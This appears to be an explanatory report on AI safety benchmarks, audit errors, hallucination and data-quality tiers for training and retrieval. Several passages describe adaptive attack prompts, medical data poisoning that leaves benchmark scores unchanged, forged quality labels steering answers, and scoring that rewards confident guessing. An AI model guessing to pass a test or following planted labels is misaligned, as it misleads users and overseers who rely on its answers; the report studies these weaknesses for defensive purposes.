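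The first published grades, in MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, covered models from 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got "Very Good", GPT-4o got "Good" and no model got "Excellent". Ministral 8B got "Fair" on its own and "Good" with a filter on its output. The grade therefore applies to the whole system, and a company that installs the model without the filter can't claim the better grade.

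MLCommons has sensible rules about when a benchmark result still applies, which SWE-bench Verified lacked. If a developer changes a tested system, for example by adding standing instructions, it must present the changed system as untested. Anyone who advertises a grade from a withdrawn version of the benchmark must label the grade obsolete and unsuitable for safety decisions.

### Errors in the grades

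The biggest known source of error in AILuminate's grades is the group of models that evaluates the responses. Ghosh and colleagues designed it to avoid passing harmful responses, so it often flags harmless ones. They argue that this matters less than it might seem, because the reference system has the same bias.

The bias only partly cancels, though. Suppose the marking catches every violation but also wrongly flags 2% of harmless responses. A chatbot with a true violation rate of 1% would score 2.98%, and a reference system with a true rate of 2% would score 3.96%. The true ratio is 0.5, which earns "Very Good", but the measured ratio is 0.75, which earns only "Good". A chatbot that never broke the rules would score 2%, narrowly missing "Very Good", and could not reach "Excellent", which has a fixed limit of 0.1%. These error rates are invented, but false alarms always make good systems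 look more like the reference.

Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that the margin of error can span several grades. They also note that each test consists of a single prompt and response, so it can't detect harm that develops over a long conversation. The prompts reflect American norms, and contractors wrote them for the test. MLCommons did not compare them with what people ask chatbots in real use, partly because privacy makes records of those conversations hard to get.

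The benchmark also doesn't test skilled attackers who adapt to a particular system. In a preliminary study that Ghosh and colleagues describe, the company PRISM Eval used a program that repeatedly improved its attack prompts, and the prompts' success rate rose from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps. A good grade on a fixed list of prompts is therefore weak evidence that a system can resist an attacker who keeps trying.

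MLCommons has since started to fill some of these gaps. It has published a draft benchmark that measures how much a system's safety drops under attack, but the report doesn't name the systems, so buyers can't yet use it to choose one. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* also mentions work on a standard for AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf.

### Does the test measure what the certificate claims?

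A test has construct validity if it measures the quality that people use it to judge. AILuminate's category for specialised advice, which includes medical advice, mainly requires that responses carry a disclaimer. Ghosh and colleagues state that the benchmark doesn't test for inaccurate medical advice. A chatbot could recommend a dangerous dose of painkiller, add "consult your doctor", and pass. This is a fault only if someone takes the grade to mean that the chatbot gives reliable medical advice.

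A model can also pass for the wrong reason. In a pilot test with images, some open models seemed safe only because they had misunderstood the harmful request. A more capable version of the same model might understand it and comply.

Medical benchmarks often test whether a model can recall a fact, not whether it will use that fact when responding to a request. *When helpfulness backfires* found that language models don't reliably refuse illogical medical requests, even when they have the knowledge to identify them as illogical. A model could therefore do well in an exam on drug names and still write a misleading note about the same drugs when a user asks for one.

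In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning*, Alber and colleagues (2025) trained language models on data that included a small amount of false medical text. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, the models' harmful responses increased by 4.8%, but their scores on standard benchmarks didn't change. Those scores would have given a hospital no reason to prefer a clean model to a corrupted one.

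*Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* concludes from this result that benchmark performance alone can't be the main sign of safety. This seems justified for tampering in particular, because a benchmark samples broadly while an attacker can concentrate on a few topics.

Alber and colleagues propose screening what the model writes. Their program compares the model's medical statements with a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships between things such as drugs and diseases. The program caught 91.9% of the harmful content, and about one in five of its warnings was a false alarm. That share would probably be higher in ordinary use, where harmful statements should be rarer. The program also depends on the database being correct and up to date. But it can catch an error that no exam question covers, because it checks the answers people receive.

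There seems to be no published study of whether certified systems do less harm in use than uncertified ones. Such a study would have to follow comparable users of systems with different grades and record what went wrong. Without one, a higher grade is evidence of better behaviour on the test, and any claim that the system is safer in use is an inference.

### When the audit is wrong

Audits revealed the faults in SWE-bench, but audits can also fail. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) document what went wrong when they audited five safety benchmarks using two small open models. They edited the questions and checked how the models' scores changed. Changes to wording or layout alone should not affect the score, while changes to a question's meaning usually should.

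In one part of the audit, the auditors changed the labels on the answer options, but a programming error kept the edits from reaching the models. The scores didn't change, so the benchmarks looked perfectly stable. In another part, a program extracted the chosen answer from each model's text. For one model on one benchmark, it extracted an answer for only 44% of the questions and counted the rest as wrong.

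The most alarming error concerned CrowS-Pairs, which tests whether a model prefers stereotyped sentences to less stereotyped ones. The scoring program treated the stereotyped sentence as the correct answer, so one model's score of 99% meant that it almost always preferred the stereotype. The score looked like excellent fairness, and nobody could have discovered the error from the number alone.

Li and colleagues introduced another error while fixing an earlier one. Their new scoring method used only the 50 most likely next words, which usually didn't include the two words it needed. When they were missing, it gave a default answer, which again made the benchmark look stable. They noticed the error only because they inspected the probabilities behind the scores.

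Even a correct measurement can be hard to interpret. In BBQ, a test of social bias, a fair model shouldn't change its answer when the question mentions a different group of people. One model's answers didn't change at all, but it scored barely above chance, so its consistency could reflect either fairness or guessing.

The researchers set six conditions for treating an audit result as confirmed. None of their ten combinations of model and benchmark could meet all six, because two of the conditions were only proposals. The result therefore doesn't show that the five benchmarks are bad. The research is also a single case study of the team's own code, so it can't show how common such errors are elsewhere.

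Li and colleagues recommend that auditors publish a log of every error they find, including the misleading number it produced and whether it arose during a repair. This would help a regulator judge how carefully the auditors had looked, but a short log could come from either careful auditors with little to report or careless ones who missed their mistakes.

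## Does training on higher-tier data reduce hallucination?

A language model can hallucinate even if everything in its training data is true. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains this using birthdays. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one person's from other people's. If the training text rarely or never gives a person's birthday, the model has almost no information about it but can still produce a plausible date.

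Kalai and colleagues show that the share of facts appearing exactly once in the training text sets a rough minimum on the error rate. Suppose a collection contains 1,000 statements about birthdays, and 200 of them are the only mention of that person's birthday. About 20% of further statements from the same sources would then concern people missing from the collection, by a statistical rule that goes back to Alan Turing. Intuitively, a collection with many names that appear only once has probably missed many others. If users ask about the same mix of people, about 20% of their questions will concern someone whose birthday the model has never read. A model that always names a date will get nearly all of these wrong, since a random guess is right about once in 365 times.

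This minimum applies to facts without a pattern, and to models that have had only their initial, general training on large amounts of text. Later training can teach a model to answer "I don't know" when it lacks the information, and a model that does this reliably need not hallucinate at all.

### What cleaning can remove

If the model remembers everything it has read, its error rate on such facts has two parts:

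error rate = u + (1 − u) × w

Suppose 20% of questions are about facts missing from the training text, and 5% of the rest are about facts the model learned wrongly because the text was false. The model then gets 24% of the questions wrong. Removing every false statement would lower that to 20%, but more checking can't lower it further because the remaining errors are about facts the text doesn't contain.

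Cleaning can also raise the error rate. Suppose that of the 1,000 statements, 200 concern people mentioned once, 300 concern people mentioned twice and 500 concern a few celebrities. A filter based on writing style drops half of the statements in each group. Of the 500 that remain, 100 concern people who were mentioned only once to begin with, and another 75 concern people who had two mentions and lost one. One-off facts now make up 35% of the collection. Even if the filter also removed every falsehood, the error rate would rise from 24% to about 35%.

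These numbers are invented, and real models fail to retain much of what appears only once in their training data. But the example shows why checking matters most for rare facts. When one page gives the wrong birthday for a celebrity, a hundred others give the right one, whereas a leaflet with the wrong dose for a rare drug may be the model's only source.

### Why models keep guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that models then keep guessing because of how benchmarks are usually scored. Most leading benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right therefore gains 0.1 points on average by guessing instead of saying "I don't know".

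In the earlier example, a model needs 475 correct answers out of 500 questions about medicines to pass. Suppose two models can each reliably answer 470. One declines to answer the other 30, scores 94% and fails. The other guesses, gets 6 of the 30 right and passes with 95.2%, despite making 24 false statements about medicines. A developer who wants the certificate therefore has a reason to train a model to guess, however clean the data is.

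Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t, and deducting t ÷ (1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If the model has a probability p of being right, answering earns it on average

p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t)

Answering raises a model's expected score only if its chance of being right is above the threshold. With a threshold of 75%, a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 3. A model that is 60% sure would lose 0.6 points on average by answering, so it should decline. One that is 90% sure would gain 0.6. This scoring only helps if the model can tell how likely it is to be right.

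### The L0–L4 framework

The most explicit attempt to connect data quality tiers with training is the five-level framework in *Data Science and Technology Towards AGI Part I*, by researchers at Tsinghua University and the Chinese company ModelBest, among others.

| Level | How developers prepare the text | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| L0, raw | They download it and leave it as it is | Archive |
| L1, filtered | They apply simple rules to remove advertisements, duplicates and unreadable text | Early training |
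| L2, selected | They use a model to pick out informative pages | Later training |
| L3, refined | They rewrite pages or generate new text, usually with a model | Late training and fine-tuning |
| L4, organised | They arrange facts in a database or similar form and check them against trusted sources | Looking up facts when answering |

Only L4 requires anyone to check facts. An L2 classifier detects features such as educational value, which a confidently written but wrong page can also have. For L3, a model tidies the wording of web pages but keeps their meaning, including any errors. For mathematics, the L3 pipeline checks the generated text for formatting errors and incomplete logic.

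The researchers tested L1 to L3 on a model with 1.2 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns during training. They trained it on 1.1 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), then trained copies of it on a further 10 billion, of which 30% came from the level under test and the rest from their standard mixture. Going from L1 to L3 raised average benchmark scores by 1.70 points in English, 2.04 in Chinese, 1.79 in programming and 7.06 in mathematics.

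Nearly all of the English gain came from one of the ten English tests, OpenbookQA, which consists of elementary science questions. Its score rose by 16.4 points, which raised the English average by 1.64 points. The other nine scores changed by less than 0.1 points on average, and two of them fell steadily from L1 to L3. The score on MMLU, the broadest knowledge test of the ten, rose from 46.9% to 47.3%.

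The OpenbookQA gain probably has little to do with science. In the researchers' longer test with mathematical text, moving from L1 to L3 raised the OpenbookQA score by 15.4 points. They take this as a sign of better general reasoning, but the small model may just have become better at multiple-choice questions, because both L3 collections include many questions and answers written by models.

The mathematics gain is harder to dismiss, but it provides little evidence about the effect of checking data. Selecting better pages (L1 to L2) raised the score by about 1 point. The other 6 points came from L3, which consists of synthetic problems, dialogues and textbook passages. In the longer test, L2 was no better than L1 at mathematics (41.1% against 41.2%), while L3 reached 49.4%. The small model seems to have gained mostly from training material that more capable models wrote.

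A separate experiment tested the order of the levels by training two new models on 120 billion tokens each, with equal amounts of L1, L2 and L3. One model got the levels mixed together, and the other got them in ascending order. The ordered model scored 1.49 points higher on average, 31.66% against 30.17%. The result is encouraging but tentative, because at this stage both models scored close to chance on several multiple-choice tests, and the published scores have no margins of error.

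None of these experiments measured hallucination. In a multiple-choice test the model has to pick an answer, so the score can't show whether the model would otherwise have invented one or admitted ignorance. The researchers describe L4 as a strong defence against hallucination, which is plausible, but they didn't test it.

### When no filter is the best filter

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*. They found that with enough computing power, it is best to leave web text unfiltered.

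Mohri and colleagues took a random sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and made five filtered versions of it. The loosest filter removed pages with hardly any common English words and kept 50.4% of the text. RefinedWeb, a standard set of cleaning rules, kept 13%. The strictest, DCLM-Baseline, also used a quality classifier and kept 2.1%. They trained models of different sizes on each version for as long as it took to find the best result, making many passes over the same text.

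Their main measure was loss, which is lower when a model gives a higher probability to the words that come next in a text. They measured it on three collections of relatively clean text, so the test didn't favour a model that had learned to imitate low-quality text.

For a tiny model with 15 million parameters, most of the filtered datasets worked better than the unfiltered sample, and more training seemed unlikely to change that. From 330 million parameters upwards, the unfiltered sample beat all five filtered datasets after enough training. The strictest filter had left only about 14 million tokens, but the unfiltered sample still won when Mohri and colleagues raised that to 100 million.

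Larger models could learn even from scrambled text. Mohri and colleagues added web pages with the words in random order to the training data. Small models did worse, but a model with 330 million parameters eventually did better with most of these additions than without them. Mohri and colleagues suggest that scrambled text still carries some information because, for example, a sentence about the capital of France would still have "France" and "Paris" close together.

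To estimate when a developer should stop filtering the whole web, they repeated the comparison with samples of up to 10 billion tokens and extended the trend. They predict that training on all 240 trillion tokens in their version of Common Crawl will beat training on RefinedWeb at around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, about 2,000 times their estimate for the largest current training runs. The prediction could easily be off by a lot because their largest sample was 24,000 times smaller than the full collection.

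### Compute and scarcity

The two projects' results are compatible because the value of filtering depends on how much computing power a developer has for each page of available text. A developer with enough computing power to use only a small part of the text should train on the best of it. Once a model has trained on the best text many times, it will learn more from new pages, even mediocre ones.

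Total compute matters less than this ratio. In one of Mohri and colleagues' comparisons, a model with a billion parameters needed about ten passes over 10 billion unfiltered tokens to beat RefinedWeb, which takes about 6 × 10²⁰ operations. The model trained on L1, L2 and L3 in ascending order used more, about 9 × 10²⁰, but its developers could draw on collections of hundreds of billions or trillions of tokens.

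With the same training budget, Mohri and colleagues' model would have had to train on the RefinedWeb version of the sample about 77 times (10 ÷ 0.13). They cite earlier research in which returns diminished after about four passes over the same text, so it isn't surprising that new pages, even poor ones, helped more than further repetition.

Another difference is that the L3 pipeline created new text, while Mohri and colleagues only removed text. They acknowledge that synthetic data could raise the amount of computing power at which unfiltered text gives better results, or could simply be better. They also expect filtering to remain important for developers with limited computing power, which for now includes everyone who trains on the whole web.

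### False text that looks reliable

Mohri and colleagues make an exception to their advice for false statements in ordinary prose. A large model can learn to treat scrambled words or random letters as a separate kind of text, which then does little damage to its ordinary writing. But false statements look like any other prose, so a model that often reads that the capital of France is Copenhagen will learn the wrong capital.

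They argue that such text is fairly rare. For four MMLU subjects, they searched Common Crawl for pages with matching keywords and had a language model judge whether each page supported or contradicted the correct answer. Supporting pages were at least 12 times as common as contradicting ones in every subject. The ratio was lowest in medical genetics, which averaged 2.80 supporting pages and 0.23 contradicting ones.

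This is reassuring for facts you might find in a textbook. It is weaker evidence about subjects that attract false claims, such as vaccines or diets, and an average can hide individual questions on which most pages are wrong. Mohri and colleagues call the check very brief and accept that a model trained on everything may learn some inaccuracies.

In an appendix, they work out when a filter makes answers more accurate. They treat a large, well-trained model as if it took a vote among the training examples most similar to the question. Let P be the share of those examples that give the right answer, and let r be the fraction of wrong examples that the filter keeps, divided by the fraction of right examples it keeps. After filtering, the share of right examples is

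P ÷ (P + (1 − P) × r)

The filter helps only if r is below 1, meaning it keeps a smaller fraction of the false examples than of the true ones. The total amount of text it removes doesn't matter here, unless it removes everything on the subject.

Suppose 1,200 pages give the right dose of a drug and 100 give the wrong one, so 92.3% are right. A filter that keeps 10% of the right pages and 5% of the wrong ones leaves 120 right and 5 wrong, which raises the share of right pages to 96%. Now suppose a different filter selects for polished writing, and the wrong pages come from a slick website that sells supplements. It keeps 10% of the right pages but 20% of the wrong ones, leaving 120 right and 20 wrong. The share of right pages falls to 85.7%, although the collection may well look better.

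This picture of a model is simplified, but it is useful for judging a tier. A grade should reduce hallucination if the checks behind it separate true statements from false ones. A grade for style, structure or educational value might happen to separate them too, but someone has to measure whether it does.

### True facts that are new to the model

Even perfectly accurate data may not prevent hallucination when used for fine-tuning, the shorter round of training that teaches a general model how to respond or prepares it for a particular job. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) sorted training questions by whether a model could already answer them. The model learned new answers slowly, and as it learned them, it made more mistakes about facts it had known before. Stopping the training early avoided much of the damage.

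The new answers were correct, so a reviewer would have approved them. But they probably taught the model to answer confidently when it lacked the relevant knowledge, much as a benchmark does when it rewards guessing.

*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) reports a more detailed test with longer answers. The researchers fine-tuned three models, each with about 7 billion parameters, to write biographies, summarise plots and explain medical terms. Some of the training text came from Wikipedia, which is community-vetted. Each model wrote the rest of its own training text before fine-tuning, producing ten texts on each subject.

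A program split the texts into single claims, and the researchers compared several ways of choosing which to keep. One method kept claims that the relevant Wikipedia article supported. Another used a probe, a small classifier that predicts from a model's internal activity whether a claim is true. A control method kept claims at random. For each text, every method kept the same number of claims, because the share of errors tends to vary with answer length. Another program then joined the remaining claims into paragraphs, or put in a refusal if none were left.

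They asked each model about subjects that were not in its training set and counted how many of its claims Wikipedia supported. These are the results for Mistral-7B-Instruct:

| Text used for fine-tuning | Biographies | Plots | Medical terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 13.6% | 34.6% |
| Wikipedia | 54.9% | 34.4% | 56.8% |
| Wikipedia, claims the probe accepted | 66.9% | 64.8% | 64.1% |
| Model's own text, random claims | 53.4% | 52.1% | 41.1% |
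| Model's own text, claims Wikipedia supported | 69.5% | 67.5% | 60.9% |
| Model's own text, claims the probe accepted | 76.6% | 70.9% | 68.8% |

The best evidence that checking facts reduces hallucination comes from comparing random claims with an equal number of claims that Wikipedia supported, all taken from the model's own writing. Checking claims against Wikipedia raised accuracy by 15 to 20 points in all three subjects.

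Training on Wikipedia helped less than the first two rows suggest. For biographies, the model did almost as well when trained on a random selection of its own claims, most of which were presumably unsupported, as when trained on Wikipedia. Much of the improvement over the original model must therefore come from something other than true training text, such as shorter answers and more refusals. For plots, the model did much better with the random selection than with Wikipedia.

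Fine-tuning on human-written text could also make models less accurate. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on Wikipedia's plot summaries reduced its share of supported claims from 47.4% to 25.8%. In a separate test with short trivia questions, fine-tuning Mistral on the correct answers reduced its accuracy from 68.3% to 44.2%. A project that graded training data only by whether it was true would have put both datasets in its top tier.

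Surprisingly, training on text chosen by the probe usually reduced hallucination more than training on text checked against Wikipedia, although the probe let through more errors. Wikipedia supported only 79.8% of the claims in the medical training text that the probe chose for Mistral. After training on that text, 68.8% of the model's own claims had support, compared with 60.9% after training on text in which every claim had support.

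The researchers' explanation fits Gekhman and colleagues' finding. The probe tends to accept claims that are familiar to the model, so the model is trained to state things it has already learned. The probe's advantage over the Wikipedia check was generally greatest for people and plots rarely mentioned online, where unfamiliar claims should be most common.

But the probe was also more likely to accept vague claims. For George Washington, it accepted that "his mother remarried" but rejected a claim about his birthplace that Wikipedia supported. The researchers controlled the number of claims but not how specific each one was. A model that has learned to be vague will make fewer false statements, so vagueness could account for part of the probe's advantage. On the trivia questions, which leave little room for vagueness, the probe did slightly worse than the Wikipedia check.

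### What the gain costs

All these improvements came with less informative answers. Before fine-tuning, Mistral made about 63 claims per biography and almost never refused. After the most successful fine-tuning, it made 10.5 claims when it answered and refused 29.3% of the time. By a rough calculation, unsupported claims per answer fell from about 44 to 2.5, while supported claims fell from about 19 to 8.

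Two people rated 100 of the new biographies and agreed that only 37% were solid, detailed responses. One entry read, in full, "Gregor Wentzel was born and is known for his work." The model also still made plain mistakes. Its biography of the former French president Nicolas Sarkozy gave 2007 as the start of his presidency but 2002 as the year he was elected.

For critical use, losing a lot of detail may be worthwhile if it reduces false statements. But a model that answers questions about medicines could get a very good hallucination score by leaving out every dose, which would make it useless to pharmacists. A project should therefore report how much information its model gives and how often it declines to answer, as *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* does.

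The measurements have some weaknesses. Wikipedia is incomplete, so some claims marked unsupported were true. The program that compared claims with articles matched human labels only 83% of the time. It also selected the claims for the Wikipedia-checked training text, though this should have favoured that text over the probe's. The models are from 2023 and 2024, and larger ones have learned more facts, which may change how much of a training set is new to them.

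The models seem to have learned, in part, to be more cautious. After fine-tuning on biographies that the probe had filtered, Mistral's accuracy on medical terms rose from 34.6% to 53.6%, although that round included no medical text. Training on medical text gave higher accuracy, 68.8%, so the subject of the training text also mattered.

Fine-tuning a model on its own writing also can't teach it new facts. If a drug came onto the market last month, the best possible result is a refusal, because the model has no true information about the drug to write. Developers who need the model to use new facts would have to teach them another way or retrieve them from a vetted source when the user asks.

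### Filtering image captions

Models that describe pictures can hallucinate objects. In *OVFact*, Wysoczańska, Buch and colleagues (2025) developed an automatic score for captions and used it to choose training data. They started with ShareGPT4V, a set of about 100,000 long, AI-written captions, often with mistakes.

To score a caption, a language model first lists the objects it mentions. Two image-recognition programs then look for each object in the picture. Precision is the share of mentioned objects that the programs find. Recall measures how well the caption covers the objects that they can see. The final score combines the two:

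score = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Combining precision and recall prevents a caption with little detail from scoring well. A detailed caption with 80% precision and 60% recall scores 0.69. A sparse caption that correctly mentions two objects but has only 20% recall scores 0.33, despite its perfect precision. When Wysoczańska and colleagues filtered captions by precision alone, the trained models left out more of what was in the picture.

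A model trained on the 40% of captions with the highest combined scores had precision 3 points higher than one trained on all the captions, and nearly the same recall. Choosing the captions that were most predictable to a model, a common substitute for quality, worked about as well as choosing at random. You would expect this from the formula for filters, because predictable text isn't necessarily true.

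The 3-point gain was measured with the same scoring method that chose the training data, so a model could have learned to score higher without hallucinating less. Two other checks suggest that the improvement is real. CHAIR, an older test based on objects that people had marked in photographs, also showed fewer hallucinated objects. People also preferred captions from a model trained on the top 20% of the data in 68.2% of side-by-side comparisons, though they may have been judging more than accuracy.

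On one set of detailed human captions, the filter's image-recognition programs found only 72% of the objects that people had described. They often had trouble with small, distant or partly hidden objects. The filter may drop a caption that correctly mentions such objects, which can reduce the training set's coverage of the details that are hardest to see. It also checks only objects and their visible features, so it would give "A nurse hands a patient a syringe" the same score if the image showed the patient handing the syringe to the nurse.

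This kind of filtering may help more reliably with captions than with biographies because a captioning model is given the picture. It can learn to describe the picture, and a caption with an invented object trains it to add things. In a biography, the model has to rely on facts it has already learned, so even a true statement can train it to go beyond them. If this is right, a team training a model to summarise medicine leaflets should remove summaries that add anything to the leaflet. A team training a model to answer from memory also has to check which approved answers the model has already learned.

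## Do models make use of trust labels and vetted sources?

Filtering removes documents that fail a check. A developer could instead keep them and attach a *trust label* to each one to show the model how reliable the document or its source is. People often judge claims by their source. They will more readily believe that a drug is harmless if they read it on a regulator's website than on the site of a shop that sells it.

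Language models usually don't get trust labels. *The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark of media literacy in language models, points out that developers train models on text with no record of where each document came from. A model can therefore tell sources apart only by superficial features such as style, and the models tested had difficulty doing so. Developers can supply the missing information by labelling documents during training, or by grading the documents a system looks up to answer a question.

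### The Cleopatra experiment

In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov et al. (2024) tested whether a model can learn which of two sources to trust. They used an open model with 2.8 billion parameters and facts about 4,000 famous people. Most of these people got an alias, a random string such as "xyz". A definition linked the alias to a name and began with a tag, another random string that stood for a source. For example, "qwerty xyz Cleopatra" meant that, according to the source "qwerty", xyz is Cleopatra.

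1. In the first stage, the model trained on definitions and, in separate documents, on questions and answers about the aliases. For one tag, the answers always fitted the definitions, so "What did xyz do?" had the answer "Queen". For the other tag they never did. One definition might link abc to Socrates, for example, while the answers about abc described someone else.
2. In the second stage, the model trained only on definitions of new aliases, some with each tag. There were no questions and answers to show which definitions were true.

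The researchers then asked the model about the new aliases. It gave more right answers about aliases that had come with the reliable tag, even though all the new definitions were correct. A model that ignored the tags would have done equally well with both groups of aliases. The tags were random and changed in each of the 20 runs, so the model must have learned the difference in the first stage.

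The questions didn't include the tags, so the model seems to have learned more from one source than from the other during training. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues examined the model's internal activity as it answered, a simple classifier could not identify which tag an alias's definition had carried. If the model doesn't retain the tag, a developer can't correct a source's grade after training by changing the label.

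*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) suggests that the model uses the rest of its training data to infer how reliable each source is, but Krasheninnikov and colleagues investigated several explanations and found none conclusive.

The model's use of the tags also depended on how reliable they were. It ignored them when the better tag was right only half the time. When the better tag was right 95% of the time, the model absorbed false definitions with that tag more than true definitions with the worse tag, even though the training answers contradicted the false ones. A model could therefore learn the few errors of a usually reliable source more readily than the accurate statements of an unreliable one.

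The effect was small but statistically clear, and the data was artificial. The effect first became noticeable in models with about a billion parameters and grew with model size, so it may be stronger in today's much larger models, but nobody has shown this with the kind of text they train on. When the name came before the alias, the effect disappeared on direct questions about who an alias was.

The researchers also used a third tag, which the model saw only in the second stage. When they asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model surprisingly did better with this unfamiliar tag than with the reliable one, which had a perfect record. It did worst with the unreliable tag. The researchers couldn't explain this. When they merged the two stages into one, the model did better with the reliable tag than with the unfamiliar one. Still, a developer can't assume that a model will be wary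 of a source just because the source has no track record.

### Source addresses in pre-training

Most research on labels in pre-training, the initial training on large amounts of text, is about making training more efficient rather than making models more truthful. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put each web page's site address, such as en.wikipedia.org, before its text. Their method, MeCo, does this for the first 90% of training and uses the text alone for the rest, so that the model also works without addresses.

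A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7% across ten tests. An ordinary model averaged 55.7% with the same amount of text and needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%, so the addresses reduced the data needed by a third.

Only one of the ten tests, TruthfulQA, focuses on truthfulness. It asks questions that people often get wrong because of misconceptions. The score rose from 35.2% to 38.5%, but this is weak evidence because Gao and colleagues trained each model only once, and each score, based on at most 1,000 questions, has a standard error of about 1.5 points. The ordinary model also reached 37.8% with more text. Just over half of the average gain came from OpenbookQA, the elementary science test that also accounted for nearly all of the English gain in the L0–L4 experiments.

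Gao and colleagues also replaced the addresses with scrambled codes that identify a source without naming it, and concluded that the labels help mainly by grouping documents from the same source. The addresses therefore don't seem to work as grades, since a model can benefit from this grouping without learning whether the source is reliable.

Users can also put a web address in front of a question. On a test of common sense, the model scored 60.9% with a trivia website's address and 53.6% with that of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. The trivia address may have helped simply by signalling that a quiz question was coming. Made-up addresses also worked, which is convenient for developers but lets anyone who can write in the prompt forge the label.

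Two other studies from 2025 found conditions in which such labels don't help. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web text, using different labels. Full web addresses sped up training, but topic labels and quality scores did not. The benefit showed up in tests only when the prompt included five worked examples. The model trained with addresses then scored 47.8%, against 46.7% for one trained without labels. Without examples, the scores were 46.9% and 46.7%. Fan and colleagues also tried MeCo and could not reproduce its gain, though they used different data and testing software.

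The result for quality scores matters most here because they are the study's closest equivalent to a data quality tier. Each page had a score from 0 to 5 for educational value. With five examples, the model trained on these scores got 46.6%, and the one trained on both scores and addresses got 46.1%, less than the ordinary model. But an automatic classifier assigned the scores without checking facts, and the pages all came from a collection already chosen for quality, so there may have been little difference in quality for the scores to capture. We can't tell from the study how labels based on expert review would perform.

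Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, found that labels can do harm. They trained models on sequences of symbols produced by 32 sets of grammar rules. Half of the training sequences came with labels that partly or fully identified the rules used. Each model then had to complete new sequences without labels. The table shows how often the results were grammatical.

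| Labels in training | First 5 symbols given | First 10 given | First 25 given |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 83% | 82% |
| Three | 7% | 88% | 88% |
| Five | 0% | 74% | 83% |

The models trained with three or five labels apparently came to depend on them and learned less about recognising the rules from a few symbols. With a longer opening, they caught up or did better, which fits Fan and colleagues' finding that addresses helped only with longer prompts. The weakness on short openings is a concern for medical systems because people often ask short questions, such as "How much ibuprofen can I take?" But the collapse may be peculiar to artificial grammars, since Fan and colleagues' model did no worse than an ordinary one on short prompts.

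Neither study shows whether labels reduce hallucination. Higuchi and colleagues measured grammar, while Fan and colleagues mainly measured training speed and general knowledge. They also had GPT-4o rate answers to 50 health and history prompts for correctness, among other qualities, but that is a small sample with an AI judge.

### Labels that are always right

Perfectly accurate labels may not be the safest kind, as Jia and Wu (2026) show in *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*. They fine-tuned three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions in which "(Reward: 5)" always appeared beside the right option and "(Reward: 0)" beside the others. When they moved the high score to a wrong option, the models chose that option 97–100% of the time, compared with 12–16% for models fine-tuned without the scores.

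An ordinary test could easily miss this problem, because the models still answered 72–78% of the questions correctly on average with the scores removed. On a set of maths questions, though, they answered only 32–41% correctly without the scores, compared with 81–87% for models whose training scores had marked the right option half the time. So the models had sometimes learned to use the scores instead of working out the answer.

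Training with the nonsense word "Florp" instead of "Reward" produced the same dependence, so the specific word wasn't important at that stage. One model also followed labels it hadn't seen in fine-tuning. When Jia and Wu put "(Quality: High)" beside a wrong option, it chose that option 80% of the time. Telling two of the models to ignore the label made almost no difference, although Jia and Wu tried only one wording.

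Following a label is sensible if the label is usually right. A model that answers 75% of questions correctly by itself would get 95% right by always following a label that is right 95% of the time. But it would also repeat the label's mistakes, and anyone who could change the label could choose the model's answer. A label on a whole document should have a weaker effect than a label on an answer, because the model still has to find the answer in the document. Even so, the model may not notice when a highly graded document is wrong.

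Jia and Wu recommend moving or removing each label while keeping the question the same, then checking whether the answer changes. A project that uses quality tiers as trust labels could test for this by giving a few true documents a low grade and a few false ones a high grade. If the model's answers always follow the grade, the content has no effect on them.

### Grading sources when the model answers

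In *retrieval-augmented generation*, a system searches a collection of documents for those most relevant to a question and adds them to the model's prompt, and the model bases its answer on them. The checked facts at the L4 level are meant for this use. Retrieval also makes corrections easier, because the system can look up a record's current grade. If ClinVar demotes a variant today, an answer tomorrow can reflect the change without anyone retraining the model.

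The system can drop every document below a certain grade, move reliable documents up the search results, or show the grades to the model so that it gives reliable documents more weight. Pan and colleagues proposed the last approach in 2024 as "credibility-aware generation", which trains a model to take credibility ratings into account. These ratings are trust labels too, so Jia and Wu's warning probably applies. A system should also store the grades separately from the documents. Otherwise, someone could write "Quality: High" on their own web page, and the model might treat it as a real grade.

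*Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tests a simple way to move reliable documents up the list. It gives each type of source a reliability value and multiplies this by the document's similarity to the question. Suppose someone asks about the dose of a drug for children, and the search finds three documents. (The numbers are invented.)

| Document | Similarity | Reliability | Result |
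|---|---|---|---|
| Forum post about this drug | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Official leaflet for this drug | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| Official leaflet for a related drug | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.57 |

The forum post would rank first by similarity alone. Adding the reliability values puts the right leaflet first, but it also puts the leaflet for the wrong drug above the forum post. If the right leaflet doesn't mention children, the model may take the dose from the wrong drug's leaflet and give a wrong answer, even if both leaflets are accurate.

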